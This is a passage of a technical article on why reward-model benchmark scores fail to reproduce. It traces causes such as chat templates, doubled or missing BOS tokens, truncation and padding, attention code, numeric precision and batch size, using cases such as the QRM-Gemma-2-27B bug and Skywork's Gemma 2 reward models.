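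The 40M version has the highest scores in the series, and it can be downloaded. Zhilin Wang, who doubted those scores, ran the model himself. Skywork AI calls the 40M version experimental and advises people to use it only for research or other non-production purposes. For most purposes it recommends the 8B model without "-40M" in its name. The two are easy to confuse. On RewardBench 2, the 40M version scores 86.5 and the recommended model scores 84.1, so a user who downloads the recommended model and expects the series' best score will get a score 2.4 points lower.

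The published scores reproduce well when the right model name is used. Liu et al. and Malik et al. both report 84.1 for the recommended 8B model, with nearly identical scores in all six domains. For the 8B model built on Qwen3, they report 78.2 and 78.4, a small difference that suggests the two teams ran the benchmark separately.

An outside team that attempted retraining could follow the published description step by step and still end up with a different dataset. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the human labels over roughly nine months. The language models that labelled the rest included commercial products such as GPT-4o and Claude, some with web search, and these may no longer be available or may answer differently today.

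## Chat templates and start-of-text tokens

A reward model with the correct weights still gives the wrong score if its input is formatted incorrectly. A benchmark stores each item as a list of messages, each with a role ("user" or "assistant") and a text. The chat template joins these messages into one string before the tokenizer turns it into numbers. A template error changes the text around the words, unlike OLMo 2's pre-tokenization, which changed how the tokenizer split them.

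### From a conversation to token numbers

Several leading reward models start from Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. sanderland's Hugging Face discussion thread *flash_attention_2* shows the output of Gemma 2's chat template for a two-turn conversation. The user asks "How do I detail a car?" and the assistant replies with a long cleaning guide.

| Part of the string | Token numbers |
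|---|---|
| BOS marker | 2 |
| Marker that opens a turn, the word "user", line break | 106, 1645, 108 |
| The question, "How do I detail a car?" | 2299, 749, 590, 8637, 476, … |
| Marker that closes a turn, line break | 107, 108 |
| Marker that opens a turn, the word "model", line break | 106, …, 108 |
| The answer, ending in "for years to come." | …, 604, 1658, 577, 2063, 235265 |
| Marker that closes a turn, line break | 107, 108 |

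Each marker is written as several characters but has its own single token ID, which ordinary text never produces. The template also replaces the benchmark's role name "assistant" with "model", the name used in Gemma 2's training.

### Missing and mismatched templates

Without a chat template, the question and answer are joined with no turn-marking tokens (IDs 106 and 107), so only the wording indicates where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

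When a template comes from another model family, Gemma 2's tokenizer has no single token for each of its markers, so it splits them into brackets, letters and other pieces of ordinary text. The reward model receives a few of these meaningless fragments at the start of every message. Interconnects compared a correct and an incorrect template on a reward model called Beaver, and lists wrong templates among the causes of unstable RewardBench results.

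Recent measurements show that the format can matter a great deal, though none isolates the effect of role markers in a reward model trained to output a score. *TOPReward* (2026) comes closest. It uses general vision-language models as reward models for robots. The reward is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether a robot has completed its task. The paper measures quality by how well the rewards correlate with the order of the video frames, since a successful robot should get closer to its goal over time. Wrapping the same prompt in a chat template lowered the correlation for Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.947 to 0.269 on one dataset and from 0.946 to 0.703 on another. For Molmo2-8B, the correlation fell by about 20% on average. *TOPReward* includes this test because Google's Gemini service always applies a template, so Gemini could not be scored in the format the paper prefers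 for open models.

The template hurt performance in that experiment, and it did so again in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). That paper tried to reproduce the baseline results of an earlier one, whose code applied a chat template to three language models but not to a fourth. It tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without the template, and all six did worse with it. Always applying the template is therefore a poor rule for reproducing a score. The rerun has to use the developer's format, which for a reward model should be the format of its training data.

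The wording of the prompt can move scores even further. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) gave reward models pairs of short scenarios and counted how often the more pleasant one scored higher. With a fixed, neutral question as the prompt, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scores 95.0 on RewardBench, picked the more pleasant scenario 41.7% of the time, compared with 69.3% when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. On pairs about everyday morality, a prompt with explicit instructions raised the model's accuracy from 39.4% to 99.6%. These prompts changed the task as well as the format, so a missing role marker should usually lower accuracy less.

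The accuracy of language models that judge answers in writing similarly depends on their scoring instructions. *Libra* (2025) compares two sets of instructions. Qwen3-32B averaged 71.8% accuracy with the first set and 78.1% with the second. Nearly all of the difference came from wrong answers, which the model recognized 56.1% of the time with the first set and 68.0% with the second.

### Zero, one or two BOS tokens

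The BOS token is easy to get wrong because both the chat template and the tokenizer can add it. If a script formats a Gemma 2 conversation as text and then tokenizes it, the template writes one BOS token and the tokenizer adds another, so the token IDs start with 2, 2, 106 instead of 2, 106. Formatting and tokenizing in one step avoids this because only the template then adds the token.

Skywork has dealt with the problem in two opposite ways. For its first two reward models, Skywork removed the BOS marker from the template and told users to let the tokenizer add it. For version 0.2, Skywork left the marker in, and a comment in the example code reminds users to remove the duplicate if they tokenize separately. The number of BOS tokens therefore depends on both the model and the script:

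| Model | Format and tokenize in one step | Format as text, then tokenize |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0 | 1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 1 | 2 |

The example code on each model card produces one BOS token for its own model. Someone who compares the two models by changing only the model name in either script will give one of them the wrong number of BOS tokens.

According to *In-Context Fixation* (2026), Llama 3.2's tokenizer adds a BOS token automatically, Pythia's has one but doesn't add it, and Qwen3.5's has none. A script that works for a reward model built on Qwen3.5 can therefore produce a doubled BOS token when someone reuses it for one built on Llama.

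Doubled BOS tokens have also appeared in RewardBench's own software. The Interconnects post shows token numbers, printed while investigating a problem with the ends of texts, for a reward model built on Mistral 7B, whose BOS token is number 1. Two of the five rows begin 1, 1, 733. The other three begin with filler tokens, so the start of their text isn't visible. The post explains that every sequence should start with a BOS token but doesn't mention that these two have a second one. Neither the post nor the Skywork cards give a figure for how much a doubled token lowers accuracy.

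### The QRM-Gemma-2-27B bug

QRM-Gemma-2-27B is a reward model that Nicolai Dorka built on Skywork's version 0.2. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) explains that the model estimates a distribution of rewards from ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The score is the average of that distribution. This design needs custom code, which users download with the weights and must explicitly allow to run.

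sanderland first noticed that the example on the model card left out the FlashAttention setting that Skywork's model requires, and Dorka corrected the card. But something still seemed wrong. On a dataset called "reward-bench-cleaned-preview", the model got only 84.5%. sanderland asked for the scores of a few items to compare.

Dorka ran RewardBench's script and posted the scores of the first 15 pairs, in which the chosen answer always scored higher than the rejected one. In the first pair, the chosen answer, a car-cleaning guide, scored 5.1876 and the rejected answer 4.0934. When sanderland then scored the same guide with the same text, attention setting and number precision, the result was 4.2351. Dorka had asked about the version of the Transformers library, but sanderland doubted that it was the cause.

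sanderland's post included the code, the string and the token numbers, so Dorka could run exactly the same test. It gave him 4.2351 too. The cause was in his custom code, which checked for a doubled BOS token and removed the extra one. Because of a bug, it also removed the BOS token when there was only one. Dorka fixed the code and told sanderland to expect 5.187, and sanderland confirmed the fix.

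The printed token IDs could not have revealed the bug because they correctly began with a single start-of-text token (ID 2), which the custom code later deleted inside the model.

The bug also explains why Dorka's own benchmark run looked normal. His 5.1876 agrees with the score after the fix, so the RewardBench script had probably sent two BOS tokens, of which the faulty code removed one:

| How the script prepares the text | BOS tokens sent | Left by the faulty code | Left by the fixed code |
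|---|---|---|---|
| Format and tokenize in one step (sanderland) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Format as text, then tokenize (probably RewardBench) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Users who prepared the text correctly got the wrong score, while a script that doubled a token got the right one. The example on Dorka's model card formats and tokenizes the text in one step, so anyone who ran it with the faulty code would have had the same problem as sanderland.

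The weights of *QRM-Gemma-2-27B*, which Dorka hosts under the username nicolinho, never changed. In the repository's file list, all twelve weight files date from the first upload, while the custom code file has a later update. Pinning a commit pins the code along with the weights, so a user who pinned an early commit for reproducibility would have kept the bug. The model has stayed in use since. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) includes it among ten open reward models and reports that it ranked third on the RewardBench leaderboard in September 2025.

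A table in a post by Li (2025) about a rival model lists QRM-Gemma-2-27B's published RewardBench score as 94.4, the unweighted average of its scores for Chat (96.6), Chat Hard (90.1), Safety (92.7) and Reasoning (98.3). That is 9.9 points above sanderland's 84.5%, but the gap does not measure the effect of the bug, because the cleaned preview is a different version of the test set and sanderland didn't say whether 84.5% was an average over sections or the share of all items won. (Weighting the four published scores by number of items would give about 95.5.) Neither of them posted a new accuracy after the fix, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the missing token.

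The low result was still a good reason for suspicion, since removing faulty items from a benchmark should not normally lower a strong model's score by 10 points. Malik and colleagues report that the model scored 76.7 on RewardBench 2, but that benchmark is harder, so the score doesn't help in judging the gap.

### Why one token can change every score

A missing BOS token affects the whole text through attention. At each layer, the model updates every token with a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it, and the weights add up to 1. Language models tend to put a large share of the weight on the first token, even when it carries no useful information. Researchers call this an attention sink. Without the BOS token, the marker that opens the user's turn comes first, and the weights change at every later token, including the one from which the model computes its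 score.

A language model does not inherently need a BOS token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes models trained with and without one. After the longer of two training runs, their accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points on five tests and by 1.1 points on a sixth. Problems should therefore arise mainly when a model trained with the token is run without it.

Whether the mismatch changes preference accuracy depends on how it affects the two answers in a pair. If an error changes the score of the chosen answer by *δ*<sub>chosen</sub> and that of the rejected answer by *δ*<sub>rejected</sub>, the new margin is

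$$m' = m + \delta_{\text{chosen}} - \delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

Every score in the benchmark could drop by 0.95 without changing the accuracy, because equal changes to the two answers in a pair cancel. A pair goes from correct to incorrect only when the chosen answer's score drops relative to the rejected answer's by more than the original margin.

An error at the start of the text may affect two answers differently, even though both follow the same prompt. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, changing the prompt for both answers in a pair reversed their order in at least 60% of the pairs about everyday morality.

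Dorka's 15 pairs illustrate how an uneven shift could affect accuracy. The missing token lowered the score of the car-cleaning guide by 0.953. The margins in the 15 pairs range from 0.34 to 2.62. Two are smaller than 0.953, and a third is 0.954. If the bug had lowered every chosen answer's score by 0.953 and left the rejected answers' scores unchanged, the model would have ranked the two pairs with the smallest margins incorrectly and gotten 13 of 15 right, or 87%.

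The effect on these pairs is unknown because sanderland posted the faulty score for only one answer. Shifting every score by the same amount cannot lower accuracy, so if the missing token caused much of the drop to 84.5%, it must have lowered the scores of many chosen answers by more than those of the rejected answers paired with them.

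## Truncation, padding and the position where the reward is read

A classifier-type reward model computes a score at every token of a text, and the evaluation code keeps only one. Training adjusts the score at a single position, usually the last token, so the code has to read the score from that position. It can read the wrong score if the tokenizer has cut the end off a long answer, or if padding tokens cause an error in locating the end of the text.

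### One trained score per text

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an OpenAI project from 2020 that trained reward models on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward models take the score at the EOS token. They also printed the scores that one small model computed at the other tokens of a summary, which ends like this:

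| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Only the 0.65 is a score trained on human choices, because the loss applies only at the EOS token. In the examples that Huang and colleagues inspected, the scores before EOS were almost always negative.

Later tokens don't affect the scores at earlier ones, so a tool that cut the summary after "leave" would report the score at that word, −4.63, instead of 0.65. The difference of 5.3 is more than three times the standard deviation of the scores from reward models of this size (1.66).

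The evaluation has to end the text with the same token the training data ended with, which doesn't have to be EOS. With Gemma 2's chat template, for example, the standard reading rule takes the score at the final line break. Huang and colleagues suspect that any special token would work, and mention a talk in which Andrej Karpathy said that OpenAI's newer systems read the score at a token reserved for the purpose.

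### How the software finds the position

Texts processed together form a rectangular batch, with one text per row, so the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the right or left of the shorter ones. The Transformers library then has to find where each text ends. According to Hugging Face's documentation for GPT-2 classifiers, the library takes the last token in each row that is not a padding token, or simply the last token in the row if the model's configuration names no padding token.

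Consider a batch of two short texts:

- BOS · It · is · Paris · EOS
- BOS · Rome · EOS

The second text needs two padding tokens. The table shows where the current rule reads its score and where an older rule read it. The older rule counted the non-padding tokens and read the score that many places along the row.

| Padding | Second row | Older rule reads at | Current rule reads at |
|---|---|---|---|
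| Right | BOS · Rome · EOS · PAD · PAD | EOS | EOS |
| Left | PAD · PAD · BOS · Rome · EOS | BOS | EOS |
| Right, with EOS as padding | BOS · Rome · EOS · EOS · EOS | Rome | Rome |
| Left, with EOS as padding | EOS · EOS · BOS · Rome · EOS | second filler token | Rome |

With left padding, the older rule reads the reward too early by the number of padding tokens. Here it reads at BOS, before any of the answer. The amount of padding depends on the longest text in the batch, so the same answer could get different scores in different batches, and the correct score when processed alone.

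The library adopted the current rule in stages. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) started with Gemma and extended the correction to other classifiers in January 2025. In 2026, Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* corrected the one remaining model, the biomedical model BioGPT, and described its earlier outputs as "silently wrong". Someone who reruns an old evaluation with a new version of Transformers may therefore read scores from a different position than the original evaluator did.

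The current rule still picks the wrong position when EOS is also the padding token. Hugging Face (2025) implements the rule by comparing token numbers, so the code can't distinguish the real EOS from padding and reads the score at the last word instead. This happens in every row, including the first text in the example, which has no padding and gets its score at "Paris". This isn't a problem if the developer trained the model with the same setting, because training also adjusted the score at that position. The positions don't match when training and evaluation use different padding tokens.

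An evaluator can cause such a mismatch just by trying to speed up a run. When a model's configuration names no padding token, the code reads the score at the last token, EOS, and raises an error if given more than one text at a time. Huang and colleagues describe using EOS as the padding token as common practice. Doing so in the configuration removes the error but also moves the reading position back by one token. In their example, the score would drop from 0.65 to 0.24. They avoid this by adding a separate padding token.

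Models built on Llama 2 need care because the original has no padding token. Hugging Face's *Llama 2* page tells users to add one. The tokenizer also doesn't add an EOS token by default, so the sequence ends with the last token of the answer unless the chat template or a setting adds one.

A similar problem occurred in text generation, where a check for wrongly placed padding gave false warnings for Qwen3, whose padding token has the same ID as another special token. The correction, *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, makes the check use the attention mask, which marks real tokens with ones and padding with zeros. The classifier code passes this mask to the model but doesn't use it to find the position where the reward is read.

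### Keeping padding out of the calculation

The mask also stops the model from treating padding as text. In an example from Hugging Face's *NLP Course documentation*, a classifier with two outputs gives a short text 0.58 and −0.41 when it processes the text alone. With one padding token added and no mask, the outputs are 1.34 and −1.22.

Most reward models depend less on the attention mask with right padding, because the filler comes after the text and earlier tokens can't attend to it. Left padding puts the filler first, so the mask is essential. The code must also number positions from the first real token, or the model will treat the text as starting further along than it does. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code. According to the Chinese edition, *使用 PPO 算法进行 RLHF 的 N 步实现细节*, the Transformers library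 could match the old code's outputs exactly, but only with left padding and the correct position numbers.

The padding side hardly affects the score when the code handles padding correctly. Huang and colleagues compared left and right padding of the prompts on their 6.9B reward model and found an average score difference of about 0.0005. Their reproduction needed right padding to train the reward model and left padding for prompts during reinforcement learning, because the language model continues each row from its right-hand end. A script that vwxyzjn posted for comparing the two layouts reads the reward at the token just before the first padding token. For left-padded prompts, it starts the search after the prompt so that it doesn't stop at the padding in front.

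A padding difference much larger than 0.0005 therefore suggests a wrong reading position, mask or position number.

### The truncated answers in DPA-v1

Tokenizers can also truncate texts, that is, shorten those that exceed a set limit. Nathan Lambert found a fault of this kind before the 2025 correction to Transformers, while investigating why RewardBench results changed with the batch size. For that investigation, he prepared the five rows of token numbers with the doubled BOS tokens, using RLHFlow/RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1, whose tokenizer uses number 2 as both the EOS token and the padding token.

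Three of the rows end in 2, the EOS token, as they should. The other two end in 970 and 473, which are ordinary text tokens. The tokenizer truncated these two rows from the right without adding an EOS token, even though Lambert had turned on the setting that adds one, as Interconnects explains. Neither row has padding, so both the older and the current rule would read the score at the last remaining token, in the middle of an answer.

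The effect of truncation on preference accuracy depends on which answers are too long. If only one answer in a pair exceeds the limit, the code compares a score read at EOS, where the model was trained to give one, with a score read at a position where it was not. In the summarization models, scores before EOS were almost always negative, so the truncated answer would usually lose regardless of its quality. The benchmark would then partly measure whether the better answers are shorter. If the prompt alone fills the limit, truncation removes both answers and the two scores are identical.

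Lambert changed RewardBench to stop truncating texts and to pad them on the left. He reports accuracy before and after these changes for the Beaver reward model, which was run with a wrong chat template, but not for DPA-v1. At a batch size of 1, Beaver's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 46.6%, or by 34 of 985 items. A batch of one text normally has no padding, so the gain probably came from the truncation setting.

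These settings can also produce an extra EOS token. Interconnects says that forcing the tokenizer to add one sometimes produces two, and that this should cause only minor problems, if any.

### Maximum length

Turning truncation off keeps the end of the answer, but the text may then be longer than any in the reward model's training data. *Reward Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training tool, gives a default limit of 1,024 tokens. The tool drops a comparison if either answer exceeds the limit. A reward model trained with that default has not been trained to score longer texts, so its score for a 3,000-token answer is an extrapolation even if the code reads the score at the right position.

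The summarization project shortened the prompt instead. If a Reddit post was too long, the code removed its last paragraph and kept the "TL;DR:" that introduces the summary. In one example, this reduced the prompt from 519 tokens to 449, below the limit of 512. The summary and its EOS token stayed whole, and the input still consisted of complete sentences. Cutting a RewardBench prompt this way would preserve the position where the reward is read, but it could remove the instruction that makes one answer better than the other.

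Reinforcement learning has the same problem when a language model reaches its length limit before finishing an answer. Lambert warns that the reward model's scores for such answers are unpredictable, and recommends scoring only answers that end in EOS and penalizing the rest. Huang and colleagues give unfinished answers a fixed score of −1. The penalty works in training because it teaches the language model to finish. In a benchmark, a penalty would lower an answer's score because the evaluator's settings cut it off.

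The truncation limit can be ambiguous. While tracing the missing BOS token in QRM-Gemma-2-27B, sanderland noticed two maximum lengths in the model's files: 8,192 tokens in the configuration, which is the number of positions the model supports, and 4,096 in the tokenizer's file. Dorka's reply left open which one applies, but he had run RewardBench with the limit set to 4,096.

Suppose a prompt and answer total 5,000 tokens. With truncation on and a limit of 4,096, the last 904 tokens are cut, including the turn-closing marker and the line break. With a limit of 8,192, nothing is cut. Both runs give a repeatable score, and both evaluators could truthfully say that they used the limit in the model's files. The two results can differ only on texts longer than 4,096 tokens, so counting those texts gives an upper bound on how much of a mismatch the limit can explain.

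### Models with several outputs

Even at the right position, there may be several scores instead of one. The scoring layer in Transformers has as many outputs as the model's configuration specifies, and a standard reward model needs only one. According to Interconnects, many released reward models have more. Some were configured that way by mistake, such as an older reward model from OpenAssistant, while DPA-v1 has several outputs because its developers designed it for a finer-grained kind of RLHF.

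The evaluator then has to know which output to use, or how to combine them. Suppose that a model has one output for helpfulness and another for verbosity, and gives two answers these scores:

| | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Sum | Helpfulness minus half of verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Answer A wins on the first output and on the sum, but Answer B wins if the evaluator subtracts half of the verbosity score. The weights, the text and the reading position are the same in all three cases. A script that always takes the first output may therefore not reproduce the developer's published score.

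Some developers put the rule for turning a model's outputs into a score in their code, as Dorka did for QRM-Gemma-2-27B. The example code for Skywork-Reward-V2 by Liu and colleagues explicitly requests one output when it loads the model. The same request would not work for a model like DPA-v1, because a layer with one output has a different shape from the stored weights and contains no rule for combining several outputs. To reproduce such a model's score, an outsider needs the developer's formula, including the weight on each output.

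## Attention code, number precision and batch size

Two computers can load the same weights, receive the same tokens, read the score at the same position and still get different results. Sometimes the attention code on one of them omits a step that the model needs, which can change a score by more than 20. More often, they add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. That usually changes a score only slightly, but it can reverse the order of two answers with almost equal scores.

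### Attention code and the missing step in Gemma 2

Attention gives a raw score to each token that the model can draw on, then converts these scores into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The Transformers library offers three implementations. The "eager" code runs the steps one by one. SDPA (scaled dot-product attention) combines them in a single function from PyTorch, the software library on which Transformers runs. FlashAttention, a separate package, processes the text in blocks to save memory. Its page, Dao's *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1* (2026), lists a founding paper with "Exact Attention" in the title, so its results should match the eager code's apart from rounding, provided that both compute the same formula.

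Gemma 2 uses an unusual formula. Before converting raw scores into weights, it limits them to between −50 and 50, a step known as soft-capping:

$$s' = 50\,\tanh\left(\frac{s}{50}\right)$$

Omitting the cap changes attention weights most where raw scores are large. If two tokens have raw scores of 60 and 64, the second gets 98% of the weight they share without the cap. The cap reduces the scores to 41.7 and 42.8, and the second token's share falls to 76%. Scores of 6 and 10 are also 4 apart, but the cap hardly changes them, so the second token gets 98% either way.

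According to Google's technical report, *Gemma 2*, common FlashAttention code could not apply the cap when the model came out, so Google removed the cap from Transformers and from vLLM, another program for running language models. A member of the Gemma team gave the same explanation in *Flash attention 2 is not working*, a thread about the 9B chat model, and expected "minimal performance differences" without it.

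Hugging Face soon switched the 27B Gemma 2 model's default from SDPA to eager attention. In *Default attention to eager implementation*, lysandre blamed most of the problems with Gemma 2 on having FlashAttention or SDPA on by default. The change was made to the settings in Google's own repository, but reward models built on Gemma 2 have separate repositories. Hugging Face's *Gemma2* documentation also lists the cap of 50 among the model's settings, yet its sample code for a compressed 27B model still specifies SDPA.

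lysandre doesn't name the step that SDPA omitted. It was most likely soft-capping. Gemma 2's other unusual feature is that every second layer can only look back 4,096 tokens, and the reward model scores that went wrong came from much shorter texts.

### The Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B mismatches

Skywork warns on the model card for version 0.2 of this reward model that the default SDPA code could "significantly degrade performance", and tells users to choose FlashAttention 2 or eager. The card includes a test that anyone can run, which scores two answers to a question about how many apples each of three people gets. The correct answer should score 0.5625, and the other, which leaves one person out of the count, should score −8.5.

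In *unexpected results*, ShikaiChen got scores of −4.5 and −6.03. ShikaiChen had checked the SHA-256 hash of every file, so the files were not the cause. The smaller 8B reward model, which is built on Llama 3.1 and has no soft-capping, gave the expected scores on the same computer. Skywork replied with the package versions it had used, and upgrading FlashAttention from 2.5.6 to 2.6.3 solved the problem.

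The version of FlashAttention therefore mattered too. A copy of the package's documentation on Context7's *flash attention* page describes an option for "Gemma-2-style softcapping", which is off unless the calling program sets a cap. If version 2.5.6 lacked that option and 2.6.3 had it, the upgrade would have restored the missing step.

A second case involves the first release of the same reward model. sanderland, in *Interpretation of scores*, had noticed that its margins were four to five times larger than those of other reward models, and compared scores with and without FlashAttention. One pair of answers was about Sony's plans for the next five years:

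| Pair | Attention code | Labelled better | Labelled worse | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Skywork's setup | 0.56 | −8.5 | 9.1 |
| Apples | FlashAttention 2.5.6 | −4.5 | −6.0 | 1.5 |
| Sony | FlashAttention | −29.1 | 1.07 | −30.2 |
| Sony | No FlashAttention | −27.5 | −21.1 | −6.4 |

Neither mismatch changed which answer scored higher. The right answer about apples scored higher both times, although its Bradley–Terry probability fell from 99.99% to 82%. The "better" answer about Sony scored lower both times. Someone who judged the code by the Sony pair alone would choose the wrong setting, because the "better" answer loses by a smaller margin without FlashAttention. Over many pairs, sanderland found good accuracy with FlashAttention and much worse accuracy without it. sanderland also reported a "huge regression" in Dorka's QRM-Gemma-2-27B, built on version 0.2, when the setting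 was missing. The size of the loss in benchmark points is unknown because sanderland gave no accuracy for the wrong setting in either thread.

The advice on eager attention code is inconsistent. In *Reward model returns 0 scores for all cases*, iseesaw ran a Skywork reward model on four graphics processors (GPUs) and got zero for every answer. Skywork couldn't reproduce this on two, four or eight GPUs, and suggested trying eager. When another user later reported the same zeros on eight GPUs, Skywork advised against both SDPA and eager. FlashAttention 2 with Skywork's listed package versions is the only setup that both the card and this thread recommend.

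A reward model that outputs zero for every response is easy to notice, because RewardBench (Lambert et al.) counts ties as losses and the model would score 0%.

### Rounding in 16-bit numbers

When ShikaiChen loaded the 27B model in float16, both scores came out as NaN ("not a number"). Float16 and bfloat16 both store a number in 16 bits, but float16 keeps more digits and can't represent anything above 65,504, while bfloat16 keeps fewer digits and reaches about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A value above the limit becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, which is probably what happened in the 27B model. Skywork had trained and evaluated its models in bfloat16 and had not tested float16. ShikaiChen found that the 8B model did slightly better on RewardBench in float16, so no single format suits every reward model.

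Bfloat16 is coarse enough to create ties. For magnitudes between 16 and 32, it can store only multiples of 1/8, which is why sanderland's scores of −27.5, −29.125 and −21.125 are all multiples of 1/8. Two answers with exact scores of −21.10 and −21.15 would both be rounded to −21.125, and RewardBench would count the tie as a loss even if the better answer scored higher before rounding. Float16 has steps of 1/64 in that range and would store the two scores as different values.

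Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can store only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives the same result. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs often keep running totals in 32 bits, which makes the errors much smaller, but the result can still depend on the order.

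Batch size affects the order in which a GPU adds numbers. The GPU splits a long sum into blocks, adds up each block and then combines the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of texts in a batch changes how the code divides the work, which changes the size and order of the blocks. The same text can therefore get a slightly different score in a batch of 20 than it gets alone.

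Using 32-bit numbers throughout reduces these differences, but Interconnects reports that it didn't remove them in the maintainers' tests. Interconnects also reports that the problem is common in models with rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating parts of its internal representation. Most modern language models use these embeddings.

### When a rounding error flips a verdict

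Suppose that a rerun changes each score by at most *ε*. The margin *m* can then change by at most 2*ε*, so the verdict on a pair can flip only if

$$|m| \le 2\varepsilon$$

Suppose a chosen answer scores 4.26 and the rejected one scores 4.22, a margin of 0.04. If a rerun lowers the first score to 4.23 and raises the second to 4.24, the win becomes a loss. Reversing a pair with a margin of 2.6 would take a disturbance 65 times as large as reversing this one.

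Evaluators who have the individual scores can check whether rounding could explain a mismatch. If rounding moves each score by at most 0.05, they can count the pairs with margins between −0.1 and 0.1, since only those results could change. If more pairs than that changed, rounding cannot be the only cause.

### The batch-size tests on UltraFeedback

RewardBench's maintainers began looking into batch size after a user reported that one reward model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, scored 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% at batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3. The test data were 985 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of preference comparisons. Lambert repeated the test on this model and two others, an older one from OpenAssistant and a strong one that he considered correctly implemented. Converted from percentages, the numbers of pairs that each model got right were:

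| Reward model | Batch of 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 753 | – | – | 759 | 764 | 11 |
| OpenAssistant | 581 | – | – | 590 | 591 | 10 |
| Beaver cost, correct template | 445 | – | 453 | 449 | 454 | 9 |
| Beaver cost, wrong template | 459 | 471 | 472 | 460 | 458 | 14 |
| Beaver cost, wrong template, before fixes | 425 | – | – | 470 | – | 45 |

The fixes were the changes to truncation and padding. The fourth row appears to include them, since Lambert contrasts it with the fifth, which he describes as "without the fixes", but the post's wording leaves some doubt.

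The differences are net figures. The strong model's 11 extra wins could come from 11 losses that became wins, or from 20 losses that became wins and 9 wins that became losses. Average scores don't distinguish these cases. The strong model's average margin fell from 2.644 to 2.631 as the batch size rose from 1 to 20, even though it won more pairs.

A rough calculation suggests that the disturbances moved some margins by at least 0.13 or so. At least 11 losses must have become wins. If the strong model's margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.64, and 77% of them are positive, then only about 8 of the 985 pairs have margins within 0.05 of zero, and the 11 losing pairs closest to zero have margins down to about −0.13. The shifts could have been smaller if more pairs lie close to zero than a normal distribution predicts.

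Lambert hypothesized that reward models with larger average margins are less sensitive to noise. These results give that little support, because the OpenAssistant model's average margin is only 0.82, yet its results varied by 10 items, about the same as the strong model's 11. This may be because the number of pairs with margins near zero matters more than the average margin, and by the same rough calculation the OpenAssistant model should have only about a third more such pairs than the strong model.

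Lambert concludes that an error of 1–3% is "unavoidable" on most accuracy results. On 985 items, that is about 10 to 30 items. His measurements in the first four rows of the table vary by 0.9 to 1.4 points, which supports the lower end of the estimate. He doesn't explain the upper end, which may allow for different hardware and software. At batch size 1, his result before the fixes differed from the user's by only about 0.2 points, and he suggested that different PyTorch versions and machines could explain such differences. The 1–3% range describes what happens when the batch size changes, and an evaluator who knows the original batch size can avoid that variation by using it again.

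Before the fixes, wins rose from 425 (43.1%) to 470 (47.7%), a jump too large to treat as ordinary rounding. It is also odd, because the average scores of the chosen and rejected answers each moved by less than 0.001. Exact ties could explain this pattern. They count as losses, and they can occur when truncation leaves both answers in a pair with the same text. If the larger batch changed the two scores by even slightly different amounts, about half of the ties would become wins, so some 90 ties would be enough to produce the 45 extra wins. Lambert published only totals and averages, so this remains a guess that the individual scores could confirm or rule out.

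### Why the Beaver cost model scores below 50%

Every Beaver result is below the roughly 50% that random guessing would give on these pairs. The cost model's name suggests that lower scores are better, which would explain these results. PKU-Alignment built the model to measure harm. The training objective in *BeaverTails* (2023) pushes the cost above zero for unsafe text and below zero for safe text, and also ranks the more harmful of two answers higher. In the example on PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model* page, a polite reply to "hello" gets −10.75. Researchers who want higher numbers to mean better answers have to reverse the sign, as *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) does when it reports a cost of −4.71 as a harmlessness score of 4.71.

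RewardBench's software appears to reverse the sign of the cost already, so that the less harmful answer wins. The README in its GitHub repository reports that the model gets 97% to 100% on the main benchmark's three sets of questions that a model should refuse to answer. Raw costs would have favored the more harmful answers and given close to 0%. Lambert's averages on UltraFeedback also suggest that the sign is reversed. With the correct template, chosen answers average 3.6 and rejected ones 3.8, whereas the raw costs of mostly harmless text should be negative.

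The low accuracy therefore comes mainly from using the model for something it wasn't built to do. UltraFeedback's labels reflect the general quality of an answer, while the cost model measures only whether it is harmful. In the printed results, the model scores 28.4% on harmless questions that contain alarming words, where the right answer is to help. Undoing the sign reversal would raise its UltraFeedback accuracy to about 54%, ignoring ties, but the model would then prefer harmful answers.

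This also explains why the wrong chat template gave higher accuracy than the correct one at all four batch sizes where Lambert tried both. The average margin was −0.16 with the correct template and −0.09 with the wrong one. The correct template strengthened the model's own preferences, which disagree with UltraFeedback's labels, so higher accuracy does not prove that the input format is right.

### The DeBERTa fault

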